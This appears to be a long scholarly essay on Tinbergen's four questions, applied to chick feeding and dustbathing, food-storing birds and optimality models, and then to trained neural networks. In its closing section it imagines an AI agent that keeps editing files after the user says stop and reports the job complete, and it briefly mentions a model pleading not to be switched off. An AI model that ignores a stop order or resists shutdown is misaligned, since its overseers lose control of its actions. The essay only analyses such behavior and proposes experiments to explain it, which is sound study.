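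Woodruff and Starr (1978), in *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*, report results that are harder to reconcile with Hogan's view. They force-fed chicks from hatching, so that the birds never approached or pecked at food or water. They then lit up a key before force-feeding each chick food, water or sand. Chicks approached the key and made feeding movements at it when it signaled food, and drinking movements when it signaled water. They did not respond this way when it signaled sand, which was also force-fed. A signal for food can therefore elicit feeding movements in a chick that has never pecked at food, which suggests that some connection between food and pecking exists before the chick has learned that pecking leads to swallowing. This doesn't refute Hogan, since making a chick peck at a signal is different from making it peck more when it is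 short of food.

Other parts of feeding develop on their own schedules. One-day-old chicks already learn to associate the look of an object with its taste and feel, and treat it as food or not accordingly. The long-term effects of eating don't influence these choices until after day 3, and the sight of food seems to start making chicks hungrier between days 3 and 5. Pecking also serves more than one purpose. *Pecking and initial drinking responses in young domestic fowl* (Hunt and Smith, 1967) reports that inexperienced chicks peck at small, shiny, high-contrast objects, which leads them to dewdrops as well as food. The chicks did not drink when they first saw a pool of water, and usually began only once water was in their bills.

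Hunger controls chicks' pecking on day 4 but not on day 1, so two experimenters who withheld food, one on each day, would reach opposite conclusions that were both correct for the chicks they tested.

### Dustbathing without dust

Adult fowl bathe in dust about every other day. The bird rakes the ground with its bill, scratches, squats and tosses dust into its feathers by shaking its wings. It rubs its head and sides in the dust, and after twenty minutes or more it stands up and shakes itself. *Why in earth?* (Olsson and Keeling, 2005), a review of research on the behavior, describes good evidence of a benefit. Hens kept without litter for 32 days had greasier, less fluffy feathers, which returned to normal once the birds could bathe again.

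Klaus Vestergaard, Hogan and J. P. Kruijt tested whether birds learn to group the dustbathing movements together from what the movements do to their feathers. They raised small groups of junglefowl chicks either on sand and grass or on wire mesh. When the birds were about two months old, the researchers divided each dustbathing bout into quarters and counted five of the movements in each quarter. The birds on wire had nothing to toss into their feathers, but according to Hogan they made almost the same movements, about as often and in the same order. They therefore cannot have learned the sequence from its effects.

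Later studies found larger differences. Olsson and Keeling describe one in which chicks on wire had shorter dustbathing bouts at 20 to 23 days old than chicks on sand. The chicks on wire did not rub their sides, and they pecked, sometimes at each other, instead of raking with the bill as the chicks on sand did. In another study, birds that had no litter for their first four weeks bathed less often as adults. The basic sequence develops without dust, but some of its parts seem to depend on dust more than others.

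A second candidate is the time since the last bath. Hogan and two colleagues kept chicks on wire and gave them an hour on sand after one, two or four days without it. They measured dustbathing by counting vertical wing shakes. Chicks bathed more after a longer wait. This effect was present by day 8, about when chicks start to bathe, and unlike the effect of hunger on pecking, it did not seem to require any particular experience. Borchelt reported in *Dustbathing in Bobwhite Quail (Colinus virginianus)* that going without dust increased the frequency of some components of the bath. Wing shakes are only one component, so counting them may not show how the others change.

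Grease also builds up while a bird waits, so the grease might make the bird bathe. *Regulation of dustbathing in feathered and featherless domestic chicks* (Vestergaard, Damm and colleagues, 1999) describes a test that separated the effects of grease and time, using chicks without feathers and feathered chicks that had learned to bathe on glass with sand underneath. Neither group could clean its plumage by bathing. Both still bathed more the longer they had gone without a bath, and made up for it later when the experimenters reduced the amount of bathing. The behavior therefore continued, with much the same timing, without its benefit.

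Grease may still have some effect in older birds. Hens without a preen gland, which produces the oil, also bathed more after a wait, but they bathed more overall than intact hens and their plumage looked untidier. The review *The significance of fowls bathing in dust* argues that hens monitor the grease on their feathers, and that the grease becomes a cause of bathing once they have experienced the effects of bathing in litter. Both accounts could be right if time alone is enough to make chicks bathe and grease becomes an additional cause later. Changing only the grease in experienced adults would be a good test.

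Recognizing dust depends much more on experience. Vestergaard and Hogan raised chicks on wire and gave them regular sessions on coal dust, white sand or a skin of junglefowl feathers. At one month, some of the feather-experienced birds stably preferred to bathe on feathers, although most of that group had bathed on the wire of their home cages instead. In *A Model of Feather Pecking Development Which Relates To Dustbathing*, Vestergaard and Lisborg (1993) trained chicks on either feathers or sand for an hour a day from day 3. Olsson and Keeling report that in later choice tests, sand-trained birds bathed only in sand, while feather-trained birds at first bathed mostly on feathers. The feather-trained birds gradually switched to sand over three tests, but they took longer to begin. A bird can therefore dustbathe with nearly normal movements and timing on a useless material.

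### Parental care in doves and rats, feeding in mice

Changing one hormone often affects some parental behaviors but not others. In the 1950s, the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman found that ring doves sat on eggs in response to one hormone and fed young in response to another. A pair that finds a nest with eggs in its cage normally courts and builds for several days before sitting on the eggs, but doves he had injected with progesterone sat within hours. He also injected doves with prolactin, which makes the crop produce a milky food for the young. Most of the birds that had bred before then fed a young dove, but none of the inexperienced ones did.

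Keer and Stern (1999) found an even clearer separation between maternal behaviors in nursing rats. When they blocked receptors for dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region, the mothers retrieved and licked their pups less but nursed them more. A weaker "maternal drive" would explain the drop in retrieving and licking but not the increase in nursing.

Feeding in adult mice comes much closer to having one cause. A small group of nerve cells in the hypothalamus, called AgRP neurons after a protein they make, becomes active when a mouse is short of energy. Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson (2011), in *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training*, made these neurons sensitive to light and switched them on through an optical fiber. Activating about 800 neurons made untrained mice eat voraciously within minutes, and activating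 more increased the effect. The mice ate rather than drank. Also in 2011, Krashes and colleagues switched the neurons on with a drug, which made mice search intensely for food and work harder to get it. Switching the neurons off in hungry mice reduced eating.

Searching, working for food and eating therefore all respond to one manipulation, and the experimenters identified the neurons it targets without using the behavior they wanted to explain. "Feeding drive" would be a fair name for what these neurons do, as long as it doesn't imply that they do nothing else. In *Hypothalamic Agrp neurons drive stereotypic behaviors beyond feeding*, Dietrich and colleagues (2015) stimulated the neurons in mice that had no food in the cage. The mice foraged and also performed repetitive acts, such as grooming, which stopped once they could eat. Blocking one type of receptor prevented the repetitive acts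 but had little effect on eating. Activating these neurons thus causes both eating and repetitive acts, but through partly different mechanisms downstream.

The answer also depends on the animal's age. When Luquet and colleagues (2005) destroyed the same neurons in mice, adults starved, but mice that lost the neurons soon after birth ate nearly normally, presumably because other parts of the developing brain compensated.

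### How the test can mislead

The hardest part is changing one factor alone. Removing a hen's litter deprives her of a dustbath, but also of a place to scratch, peck and forage. Olsson and Keeling point out that most experiments on whether hens will work to dustbathe actually measured whether they will work for litter, and that no study had properly isolated the motivation to dustbathe.

The presence of companions causes the same difficulty. In one experiment, caged hens bathed more when they could see other hens bathing than when they could see only litter. Only the first group had company, so the sight of bathing may not have caused the difference. When Olsson and colleagues gave every hen a companion and varied only what the companion was doing, the effect disappeared. Being alone may have discouraged the hens that saw only litter from bathing.

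Selective breeding can also change two traits at once. Two researchers bred Japanese quail for nine generations into one line that dustbathed a lot and another that dustbathed little. The birds that bathed little were also more fearful, which might suggest that bathing and fear share a genetic cause. Olsson and Keeling offer a simpler explanation, that the breeders may have been selecting for fear. The breeders chose birds by testing each one alone in a fairly new place, where a frightened quail would be slow to lie down and bathe.

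When two possible causes tend to occur together, the best way to tell their effects apart is to vary them separately. Some researchers thought that feather pecking, in which hens peck at and pull out each other's feathers, was misdirected dustbathing, while others thought it was misdirected foraging. Litter allows both, so adding it could not show which was right. Huber-Eicher and Wechsler (1997), in *Feather pecking in domestic chicks*, found that sand for bathing did not prevent feather pecking, while conditions that encouraged foraging, such as straw, reduced it. This is fairly strong evidence for the foraging explanation, though it doesn't rule out that dustbathing contributes in some birds.

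A treatment can also change an animal's general level of activity. In *Species Differences in Activity During Hunger and Thirst*, Campbell, Smith and colleagues (1966) put chickens, within 12 hours of hatching, in a device that recorded their movement. The birds deprived of food became clearly more active. An experimenter who recorded only walking and scratching might conclude that hunger already controls the chick's foraging, when the chick may just be restless. Illness can produce the opposite error, because a sick animal does less of almost everything. Measuring preening, or movement in a place with no food, helps distinguish a specific effect from a general one.

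Finally, results from one setting may not hold in another. Hogan reports that junglefowl chicks raised alone fight each other in earnest at one week old, two to four weeks earlier than chicks raised in groups. Someone who studied only chicks raised in groups could easily conclude that week-old chicks have not yet developed the mechanism for fighting.

The length of a test matters too. In one of the studies that Olsson and Keeling review, hens that had lived on sand for almost three years moved to a wire floor and did not dustbathe for the first 20 days, then began to bathe on the wire in short bouts. In another study, hens that had lost their litter also stopped at first, but by week 21 they were bathing on the bare floor about as much as other hens bathed in litter. A two-week test of either group would have suggested that hens do not bathe without dust.

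## Using purpose as a clue to mechanism

Tinbergen's group used what they knew about the purpose of eggshell removal to decide where to look for its trigger, but only their tests at the nest identified it. Researchers disagree about whether purpose can do more than suggest questions. If it can, knowing what a behavior is for should sometimes make one mechanism more credible than another before anyone has tested either.

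### Hogan and Daly

Jerry Hogan holds that cause and function are independent questions and that attempts to integrate them are muddled. The featherless chicks that kept dustbathing give his view some support, since anyone reasoning from the purpose of dustbathing would probably have guessed that greasy feathers caused it.

Daly (2015), a former student of Hogan's, disagrees with him in *On function, cause, and being Jerry Hogan's student*. Daly argues that assumptions about function always influence research into causes, and that researchers who state those assumptions come up with better causal hypotheses. Daly agrees with Hogan that people often confuse cause with function and that the confusion does harm.

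Assumptions about purpose are easy to find in studies of mechanism. Before Lehrman injected any doves with progesterone, he chose, of all the doves' behaviors, to measure sitting on eggs, presumably because eggs need warmth. There was nothing wrong with that, since the injections would have had the same effect however he had chosen what to measure.

Much of the disagreement goes away if Daly is describing where hypotheses come from and Hogan how to test them. What remains is whether purpose counts as evidence, and here some probability theory helps. Let *F* be the fact that an animal achieves a certain result in its usual surroundings, and let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be two mechanisms that might be responsible. Bayes's rule gives

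*P*(*M*₁ | *F*) / *P*(*M*₂ | *F*) = [*P*(*F* | *M*₁) / *P*(*F* | *M*₂)] × [*P*(*M*₁) / *P*(*M*₂)]

The last ratio is how much more credible *M*₁ was than *M*₂ before we knew *F*, and the ratio on the left is how much more credible it is afterward. The middle ratio compares how likely an animal with each mechanism would be to achieve the result, so knowing the purpose favors one mechanism only if the other would be more likely to fail. If both would do the job equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. If an animal with *M*₁ would succeed nine times in ten and an animal with *M*₂ only once in ten, the odds shift toward *M*₁ by a factor of nine.

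### Why food-storing birds should have good memories

The longest argument over this kind of inference concerns birds that hide food. Willow tits and Siberian tits may each store 50,000 or more seeds and insects a year, nearly every one in a different place (Brodin, 2025, *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae*). Great tits and blue tits belong to the same family but store nothing. A bird that must find thousands of scattered seeds would seem to need an unusually good memory for places, and perhaps a larger hippocampus, a brain region that birds and mammals use for spatial memory. Biologists derived both predictions from the purpose of storing food.

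There is good evidence that storing birds do use memory. In one experiment that Brodin describes, marsh tits hid sunflower seeds while an opaque cup covered one eye. In small songbirds, each eye sends its signals to the opposite half of the brain. Birds that searched with the same eye covered found their seeds at the normal rate, but when the experimenters moved the cup to the other eye, the birds did no better than chance.

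Sherry (1999), in *Adaptive specialisations of memory in birds*, reports that black-capped chickadees with hippocampal damage hid as many seeds as other chickadees and searched for them as often, but looked in the wrong places. Sherry's group then trained chickadees on one of two tasks. Some had to remember which six of 72 holes always held food. For the others, the food moved on every trial and a black card marked each hole that held it. Damage to the hippocampus made the first group worse at its task but did not affect the second. In similar tests, juncos and pigeons, which do not store food, also lost their memory for locations but not for colors after the same damage.

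The lesion experiments directly test mechanism, but they do not show whether food-storing birds have more or better spatial memory than other birds, which was the claim that started the dispute.

### The critique and the replies

By 2001 this style of research was called neuroecology, the study of the neural mechanisms of behavior guided by ideas about function and evolution. In *A critique of the neuroecology of learning and memory*, Bolhuis and Macphail (2001) accepted that it had taught biologists a great deal about the evolution of brains and of species-specific behavior. But they objected to its use for learning and memory, where they thought it rested on an arbitrary assumption that different problems engage different memory mechanisms. A food-storing bird may do better on a natural task without having a greater memory capacity, and a bird that uses its memory more need not have a different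 brain. In *Function and mechanism in neuroecology* (2005), Bolhuis used Tinbergen's terms to make the general point that function can provide clues to a mechanism but can't explain how it works.

Replies appeared in the same journal in 2002. One group of neuroecologists called the critique a useful prompt but said it overstated the views it criticized. Scott MacDougall-Shackleton and Gregory Ball argued that revising hypotheses in light of new results does not make a research approach flawed. Healy, de Kort and Clayton gave a fuller defense in *The hippocampus, spatial memory and food hoarding* (2005), arguing that knowledge of natural history had led to new predictions and a better understanding of why species differ in spatial ability and hippocampus size.

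This is a good defense of function as a source of hypotheses, though Bolhuis did not really deny that it could be one. The hypotheses still had to be tested, and the data on memory were disappointing. Healy (2022), who helped run the experiments, recounts in the review *Adding the neuro to cognition* that storers often did somewhat better than non-storers on tests of spatial memory, but that the difference was often not statistically significant. For a time the clearest contrast was in the cues the birds relied on. Storers returned to the place where they had found food, even when the experimenters had moved the colored feeder that held it, while non-storers relied less on place. But later experiments found that great tits, which don't store food, also prefer place once they have had several rewards there, and that mountain chickadees, which do, prefer color in some tasks.

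Storing tits could remember even a single location for longer than non-storing tits, but they could not hold more locations in memory, which was the expected difference. Brodin describes other experiments in which caged great tits and marsh tits watched other marsh tits hide food. The great tits were much better at remembering where it was, though they never store food. Brodin takes this as a sign that great tits are good at learning by observation. That may be right, but the result also supports the warning that performance on a task depends on more than memory capacity.

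Studies of brain size have produced conflicting results. Studies in 1989 found a larger hippocampus in storing birds than in their non-storing relatives, and later work within the tit and crow families seemed to agree. In 2003 Brodin and Lundborg pooled the published data and found no significant correlation between hippocampus size and food storing in either family, which critics of neuroecology took as support. Lucas, Brodin and colleagues (2004) reanalyzed the data in *Does hippocampal size correlate with the degree of caching specialization?* and recovered the correlation once they allowed for a difference between North American and Eurasian birds. Then Brodin (2005), in *Hippocampal volume does not correlate with food-hoarding rates in the Black-capped Chickadee*, found that hippocampus size did not predict how much two closely related species store.

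Brodin and Bolhuis, who had been on different sides, reviewed the evidence together in *Memory and brain in food-storing birds* (2008) and called it inconsistent. They suggest several reasons, including small samples and no agreed definition of "degree of specialization" or "relative volume". They also allow that the hypothesis may be false.

Brodin's 2025 figures are the best so far for the tit family. Highly specialized storers have 2.25 cubic millimeters of hippocampus per gram of body mass, against 1.17 for intermediate storers and 1.04 for non-storers. Body mass is an imperfect basis for comparison because a small tit can gain almost a tenth of its lean mass in fat in a single winter day, but that is far too little to explain a twofold difference. The figures support the prediction for the most specialized storers, but much less for the intermediate ones, which barely differ from non-storers.

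Even a reliable difference in size would be hard to interpret, because a storing bird's hippocampus grows with practice, so a large one could be partly a result of storing. *Seasonal changes in the hippocampal formation of hoarding and non-hoarding tits* reports that the hippocampus of willow tits is largest in September, when storing also peaks, and that by November it is significantly smaller and has fewer neurons. Someone who reasoned only from the purpose of storing, which is to provide food for the winter, would probably have expected the hippocampus to stay large through the winter.

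### What the chickadees have added

More recent research compares birds of the same species, which avoids many of the problems of comparing a chickadee with a great tit. Black-capped chickadees from Alaska store more food than those from Colorado, recover a larger share of it, do better on spatial tasks and have a larger hippocampus. Healy reports that the link between harsh winters, memory and the hippocampus also held along a gradient from Alaska to Kansas. It held in birds raised in captivity too, so experience in the wild can't be the whole explanation.

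Researchers in the Sierra Nevada have also followed individual mountain chickadees through their lives. They fitted the birds with electronic tags and hung arrays of eight feeders, each with a door that opened only for certain birds. A chickadee had to learn which feeder would open for it, and its score was the number of wrong feeders it visited before the right one. In *Natural Selection and Spatial Cognition in Wild Food-Caching Mountain Chickadees*, Sonnenberg, Branch and colleagues (2019) found that young birds that survived their first winter had learned the task better than those that died.

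Welklin, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees*, extended this to the whole lifespan of 227 birds. Their statistical model predicts that the best spatial learners live 3.1 years on average and the worst 1.2. Every bird got a seed at the end of each trial, however many mistakes it made, so good learners did not get more food from the test. The researchers also switched each bird to a new feeder to see how quickly it could drop the old habit. In the 207 birds scored on this second task, performance was not significantly associated with lifespan. If good spatial learners lived longer only because they were healthier or generally cleverer, we would expect scores on the second task to predict lifespan too. The evidence is still correlational, but the association seems fairly specific to spatial learning.

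The differences among chickadees also have a genetic basis. Semenov, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Genes and gene networks underlying spatial cognition in food-caching chickadees*, found nearly one hundred genes strongly associated with spatial memory. *The heritability of spatial memory and caching behaviour in a food-storing bird* contrasts the chickadees with the toutouwai, or New Zealand robin, in which differences in spatial memory seem to be less heritable. Toutouwai hide insects and other small animals for hours or days and can find fresh prey all winter, so forgetting a hiding place probably does them less harm.

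These results suggest that the neuroecologists were mostly right about function. Good spatial memory probably does help a chickadee survive the winter, and since it is partly inherited, natural selection can favor it. Healy concludes that biologists now have what they need to show that storing food selects for better spatial memory and a bigger hippocampus. Thornton and Boogert (2019), in *Animal Cognition*, were more cautious after the first of the survival studies. They pointed out that good spatial memory might also help many animals that don't store food. Male striped mice in dry parts of Africa, for example, are more likely to survive the summer drought if they have good spatial memory.

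Bolhuis and Macphail's objection about mechanism has held up better. A chickadee might survive because it has a special memory system for stored food, or because it has the same spatial memory as a junco and more of it. The survival data fit both explanations. The genetic results arguably fit the second a little better, since a large share of the candidate genes affect how connections between nerve cells change, which matters for many kinds of learning.

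The birds also need less memory than the original argument assumed. *Flexible use of memory by food-caching birds* reports that each chickadee in an experimental arena had its own stable preferences for certain sites. A bird that hides seeds in its favorite kinds of places and later searches there will find some of them without remembering any particular seed. Smulders, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hoarding titmice predominantly use Familiarity, and not Recollection, when remembering cache locations*, conclude that tits rely mainly on a sense that a site is familiar, rather than on recalling the act of hiding something there. Memory for a site lasts at least four to six weeks but apparently not all winter, and theoretical models suggest that stores can benefit a bird even after it has forgotten where they are. Several mechanisms, alone or together, can therefore lead a bird back to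 its food, so knowing that a behavior serves this purpose is only weak evidence for any one of them.

### Why a successful optimality model leaves the mechanism open

Biologists often study function by working out what an animal ought to do. An optimality model lists the animal's options, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, and calculates the best one. An animal can do what the model predicts without performing anything like this calculation, though the match may suggest that it does.

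Fat in small birds is a good case for such models. A tit with more fat is less likely to starve on a winter night but slower to escape a hawk. If *S*(*f*) is the risk of starving with *f* grams of fat and *H*(*f*) is the risk that a hawk catches the bird, the best amount of fat minimizes *S*(*f*) + *H*(*f*). Where there are no hawks, *H* is zero and the best amount is higher. Pesticides created a natural test of this prediction when they wiped out sparrowhawks over much of England in the late 1950s. Brodin reports that great tits at Wytham Woods near Oxford gained 0.9 grams on average, about 5 percent of their lean mass, and lost it again when the hawks returned in the 1970s. Tits in regions that kept their hawks showed no such change.

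The model was right, and individual birds changed weight, so the tits must have responded to something. It might have been the sight of hawks, the alarm calls of other birds, or how often something interrupted their feeding. All of these would have declined together when the hawks disappeared.

Different mechanisms can produce the same optimal behavior. Suppose a bird feeds in patches that each hold exactly 3 prey. It takes 30 seconds to fly to a patch and 10 seconds to find each prey item while any are left. The best policy is to leave as soon as the third is gone, which brings in 3 prey a minute. A bird would do this if it calculated the best policy from full knowledge of its surroundings, if it simply left after its third catch, or if it left 30 seconds after arriving.

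If the bird moved to a place where half the patches held 1 prey item and half held 6, and the two kinds looked alike, the perfect calculator would need time to learn this. It would then wait 10 seconds after its first catch, leave if it found nothing more, and otherwise stay until it had caught all six.

| How the bird decides to leave | Prey per minute, all patches hold 3 | What it does in a patch of 1 | What it does in a patch of 6 | Prey per minute, mixed patches |
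|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect calculation | 3.0 | Leaves after 20 seconds | Takes all 6, leaves after 60 seconds | 3.0 |
| After the third catch | 3.0 | Never leaves | Takes 3, leaves after 30 seconds | Falls toward 0 |
| After 30 seconds | 3.0 | Leaves after 30 seconds | Takes 3, leaves after 30 seconds | 2.0 |
| After 10 seconds without a catch | 2.6 | Leaves after 20 seconds | Takes all 6, leaves after 70 seconds | 2.8 |

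In the original patches, an observer could never tell three of these birds apart by watching them, because the middle ratio in Bayes's rule is 1 for any pair of them. In the mixed patches, they immediately behave differently. But good performance somewhere new does not prove that a bird is calculating. The bird in the last row, which gives up after 10 seconds without food, does nearly as well in the mixed patches as the perfect calculator. An observer could tell those two apart only by noticing that the simpler bird stays for 10 seconds in a patch it has already emptied.

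Behavioral ecologists, who study how behavior contributes to survival and reproduction, usually set such differences aside. In *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?*, Cauchoix and Chaine (2016) write that their field has mostly treated the animal mind as a black box. In *Exposing the behavioral gambit* (2013), Tim Fawcett, Steven Hamblin and Luc-Alain Giraldeau call this habit the "behavioral gambit", the assumption that an animal's psychological mechanisms, such as the way it learns, do not stop it from behaving optimally. It is a gambit because researchers accept a risk of being wrong in exchange for a simpler model. The assumption often works, but an animal that learns by a simple rule will sometimes behave poorly in situations the rule doesn't suit. Fawcett and colleagues recommend treating the rule, rather than each behavior, as what selection acts on.

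John McNamara and Alasdair Houston had made a similar case in *Integrating function and mechanism* (2009). They wanted biologists to ask which mechanisms would evolve in a complicated environment, instead of which behavior would be best in a simple one. In the example, suppose one ancestral patch in a hundred held only 2 prey. A bird that left only after its third catch would get stuck, on average, within two hours of foraging, so selection would quickly remove that rule. A bird that left after its third catch *or* after 10 seconds without one would avoid getting stuck and still leave a normal patch at the best moment. But in the mixed patches, it would abandon the rich ones with half the food still there. A model of the optimal behavior alone would not predict this mistake, and an experimenter can look for it.

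### When the clue is strong

A history of selection makes purpose a much better clue to mechanism. If a behavior's benefit is a selected effect, ancestors whose mechanisms failed to produce it left fewer young, so we can rule out mechanisms that would have failed in the ancestors' surroundings. We can't draw this inference from a benefit that merely happens to exist now. For example, tits benefit from the cream they get by opening milk bottles, but that is no reason to expect their brains to contain a mechanism for opening milk bottles.

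Cowbirds show how well the inference can work when the history is fairly clear. Brown-headed cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and only the females look for nests. They seem to find a nest one day and return to lay in it before dawn on another. Sherry and colleagues therefore predicted that females would have a larger hippocampus than males for the size of their forebrain, and found that they did. They found no sign of a difference in two related species that raise their own young. Other researchers then tested three more species in Argentina. Females had a larger hippocampus than males in the shiny cowbird, where only females search for nests, but not in the screaming cowbird, where both sexes search, or in the bay-winged cowbird, which raises its own young. This is better evidence than an explanation thought up afterward, because the researchers made their predictions in advance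 and because most known sex differences in the hippocampus favor males. However, the researchers measured the size of a brain region and did not test the cowbirds' memory.

The number of workable designs matters at least as much. A desert ant of the species *Cataglyphis bicolor* wanders over bare ground in search of dead insects, then runs straight back to its nest. It leaves no scent trail. Gallistel, in *The Principle of Adaptive Specialization as It Applies to Learning and Memory*, argues that the ant must be keeping track of its position by adding up its movements, because position is the integral of velocity over time:

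**x**(*t*) = **x**(0) + ∫₀ᵗ **v**(*s*) d*s*

Here **x** is the ant's position and **v** its velocity, each with a size and a direction. Without landmarks or a trail, there are few other ways to know the direction of home after a winding journey. We can therefore infer a good deal from the purpose about what the ant's brain computes, but much less about how. Gallistel does not specify the circuitry. He also suggests that all kinds of memory may store information by the same physical means, just as nerves carry sights and sounds by the same kind of electrical pulse. If so, even a good argument from purpose that the brain performs a special computation would not support the claim that it has a special kind of memory storage.

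Even when only a few designs are possible, the best evidence comes from putting the animal somewhere its mechanism no longer serves its purpose. Experimenters have picked up ants at the start of the run home and carried them to unfamiliar ground. The displaced ants run in the direction, and for roughly the distance, that would have taken them home from where they were picked up. An ant that recognized its surroundings or sensed where its nest was would correct its course or at least hesitate.

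## Asking the four questions of a trained neural network

The purpose of an animal's behavior is a good clue to its mechanisms when selection has shaped that behavior. Training also shapes the behavior of an artificial neural network, often over a few months. Whether training is a kind of selection depends on how it works.

### How training works

A neural network is a large calculation. Numbers enter a first layer of simple units, pass through further layers and come out as an answer. Every connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next.

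*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) describes an imaginary network called SmartCredit that gives loan applicants a credit score. It has ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections. Its designers train it on millions of old cases that human assessors scored. For each case, the training program measures how far the network's output is from the assessor's score and makes small changes to the weights that would have reduced the error. Nobody writes a rule about income or late payments. With different examples, the same starting network could have learned to predict people's favorite movies.

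The usual method is gradient descent. If *L* is the error and *w* is a weight, each step replaces *w* with

*w* − *α* · d*L*/d*w*

where d*L*/d*w* is how steeply the error rises as *w* increases, and *α* is a small number that sets the size of the step. Take a network with one weight that multiplies its input by *w*, and suppose that the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope is −16, so with *α* = 0.05 the weight rises to 1.8 and the error falls to 5.76. After another step the weight is 2.28 and the error about 2.1. A large language model has billions of weights, and a single step can change all of them.

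Language models begin with pre-training, in which the network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Each step makes the token that came next more probable in that context. Developers then usually train the model further. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several answers to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward. Training then makes highly rewarded kinds of answers more likely. Developers can also reward actions, such as writing a program that passes its tests.

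The reward is a number that the training program uses to change the weights. The model need not represent this number, let alone have the goal of making it high.

### Translating the questions

*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposed studying machines with Tinbergen's four questions. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) adapted the questions for interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its behavior.

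| Question | What it asks about a trained network |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | Which internal computation, given which input, produces the behavior? |
| Development | Which data, rewards and design choices gave this network the behavior? |
| Evolution | Which earlier designs did it come from, and what incentives spread them? |
| Function | What purpose does the behavior serve, and for whom? |

The evolution question makes sense even when developers train each new model from scratch because, as *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) points out, they reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked well before. Inheritance is much less orderly among machines than among gulls, though. Rivals can copy a successful trading program by watching what it does, and in an example from Rahwan and colleagues, one software update can give millions of driverless cars the same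 new behavior at once.

The function question needs the most care. Rahwan and colleagues define function by the consequences that make a behavior persist, which is close to a selected effect, but they also write about what a behavior does for people now, which is current usefulness. Whether a behavior is useful can also depend on whose interests are considered. A program that ranks posts to keep people on a website may be good for the company and bad for its users. It may still persist, because sites that use such programs tend to outcompete the rest.

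In one respect, function looks easier to establish in a network than in a bird, because the builders write down what they are training for. But He and colleagues warn that a network may learn something else. They cite experiments in which Geirhos and colleagues showed image-recognition networks unnatural pictures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The networks had been trained to recognize objects, but they relied more on texture than on shape. In ordinary photographs, a cat's shape and fur appear together, so a network can identify the cat from its fur alone.

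### Training as development and as selection

The table lists training under development because it happens to a single network and changes it through experience, much as practice changes a chick's pecking. On this reading, training gives a network no ancestors. Any selected effects the network has must come from its lineage, because developers kept a design for what it did. The evidence for those effects would be in company records and sales figures.

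Training also resembles natural selection, since some weight settings last and others disappear because of what they do. If that is enough for selection, a training run can give a behavior a selected effect, and the evidence is in the record of the run. This record can be far better than anything a biologist has, because developers can save copies of the network at every stage and restart training from the same point with a different reward.

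Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that selection does not require a population or reproduction. This responds to the objection that training changes only one network, while natural selection needs a population whose members reproduce. Arthur's cumulative selection requires only that a system's features vary at random, that some states last longer than others, and that each state lasts about as long as recent states did. Arthur's illustration, adapted from Richard Dawkins, is a single lock, never copied, with 23 wheels of letters. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second until they happen to spell a given phrase should expect to wait about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the wait is about ten minutes at worst.

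Gradient descent doesn't obviously meet the first of these conditions, because it calculates each change instead of trying changes at random. Arthur still counts neural networks as an example, and the difference may matter less than it seems, for two reasons. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) considers a program that makes random changes to the weights of a single network and accepts or rejects each one based on its effect on the error. As the changes get smaller, this becomes mathematically equivalent to gradient descent with some random noise. It would be odd if one of these methods gave a network functions and the other did not, when both reach the same weights in nearly the same way. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) places the random variation at the start of training. A large network with random weights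 already contains many patterns of connections, and training strengthens the ones that help reduce the error and weakens the others.

Philosophers disagree about whether training involves the kind of selection that establishes functions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as artificial selection and holds that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in lowering the error. Coelho Mollo and Millière are less sure that training involves this kind of selection, but they add that on some leading theories learning alone can establish functions.

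Whether a trained network's dispositions have functions depends on how "function" is defined. Neander's account of selected effects refers to genes, so a training run can't satisfy it. Wright's account is broader and covers a disposition that training kept because it lowered the error, since that disposition is there because of what it does. The broader account seems better here because training, like natural selection, removes variants that fail, and this removal is what makes selected effects a good clue to mechanism.

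### What training selects for

Even on the broader account, not every useful effect of a trained behavior is a selected effect. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that the probability of the next word, given the words before it, drives the changes to the weights in pre-training. True sentences may often be more probable than false ones, but if the text contains a false sentence, training makes the model more likely to produce it. Pre-training therefore selects for probable text, and it favors true text only to the extent that true text is probable. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) similarly doubts that pre-training alone gives a model functions that concern the world outside the text.

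Suppose a model with only pre-training writes a plea not to be switched off. The selected effect of this behavior is to match the kind of text people write, including stories about robots. Pre-training did not select for keeping anything switched on.

Training can select for parts of a mechanism that nobody rewarded directly. The model Othello-GPT was trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. Coelho Mollo and Millière report evidence that it formed an internal representation of the board, which allows it to predict legal moves. If so, training kept the representation because it improved the predictions, and improving them is the representation's selected effect.

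Later training can also change what a behavior is for. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) compares language models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. Once children were playing with it, the manufacturer added colors and molds, and it became a toy. Similarly, if people rate answers low for being false, further training can select for truth, at least where the raters can tell true from false.

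### A model that finishes after being told to stop

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to correct the spelling in 20 files. After it has done 12, the user tells it to stop. The agent corrects the other 8 and reports that the job is complete. This case is invented, but experimenters have seen similar behavior in real models. The four answers below are only examples of what might be true.

The mechanism might be repetition. The agent has opened, corrected and saved a file 12 times in a row, which could make a thirteenth time so probable that the message hardly affects what it does next. Or the network might represent the message accurately, but the original instruction has more influence. Or the network might represent that stopping would leave the job unfinished, and the agent might be choosing actions that prevent this. To tell these apart, an experimenter could send the message after the second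 file, when there has been little repetition, or add that another agent will do the remaining files, so that stopping no longer leaves the job unfinished.

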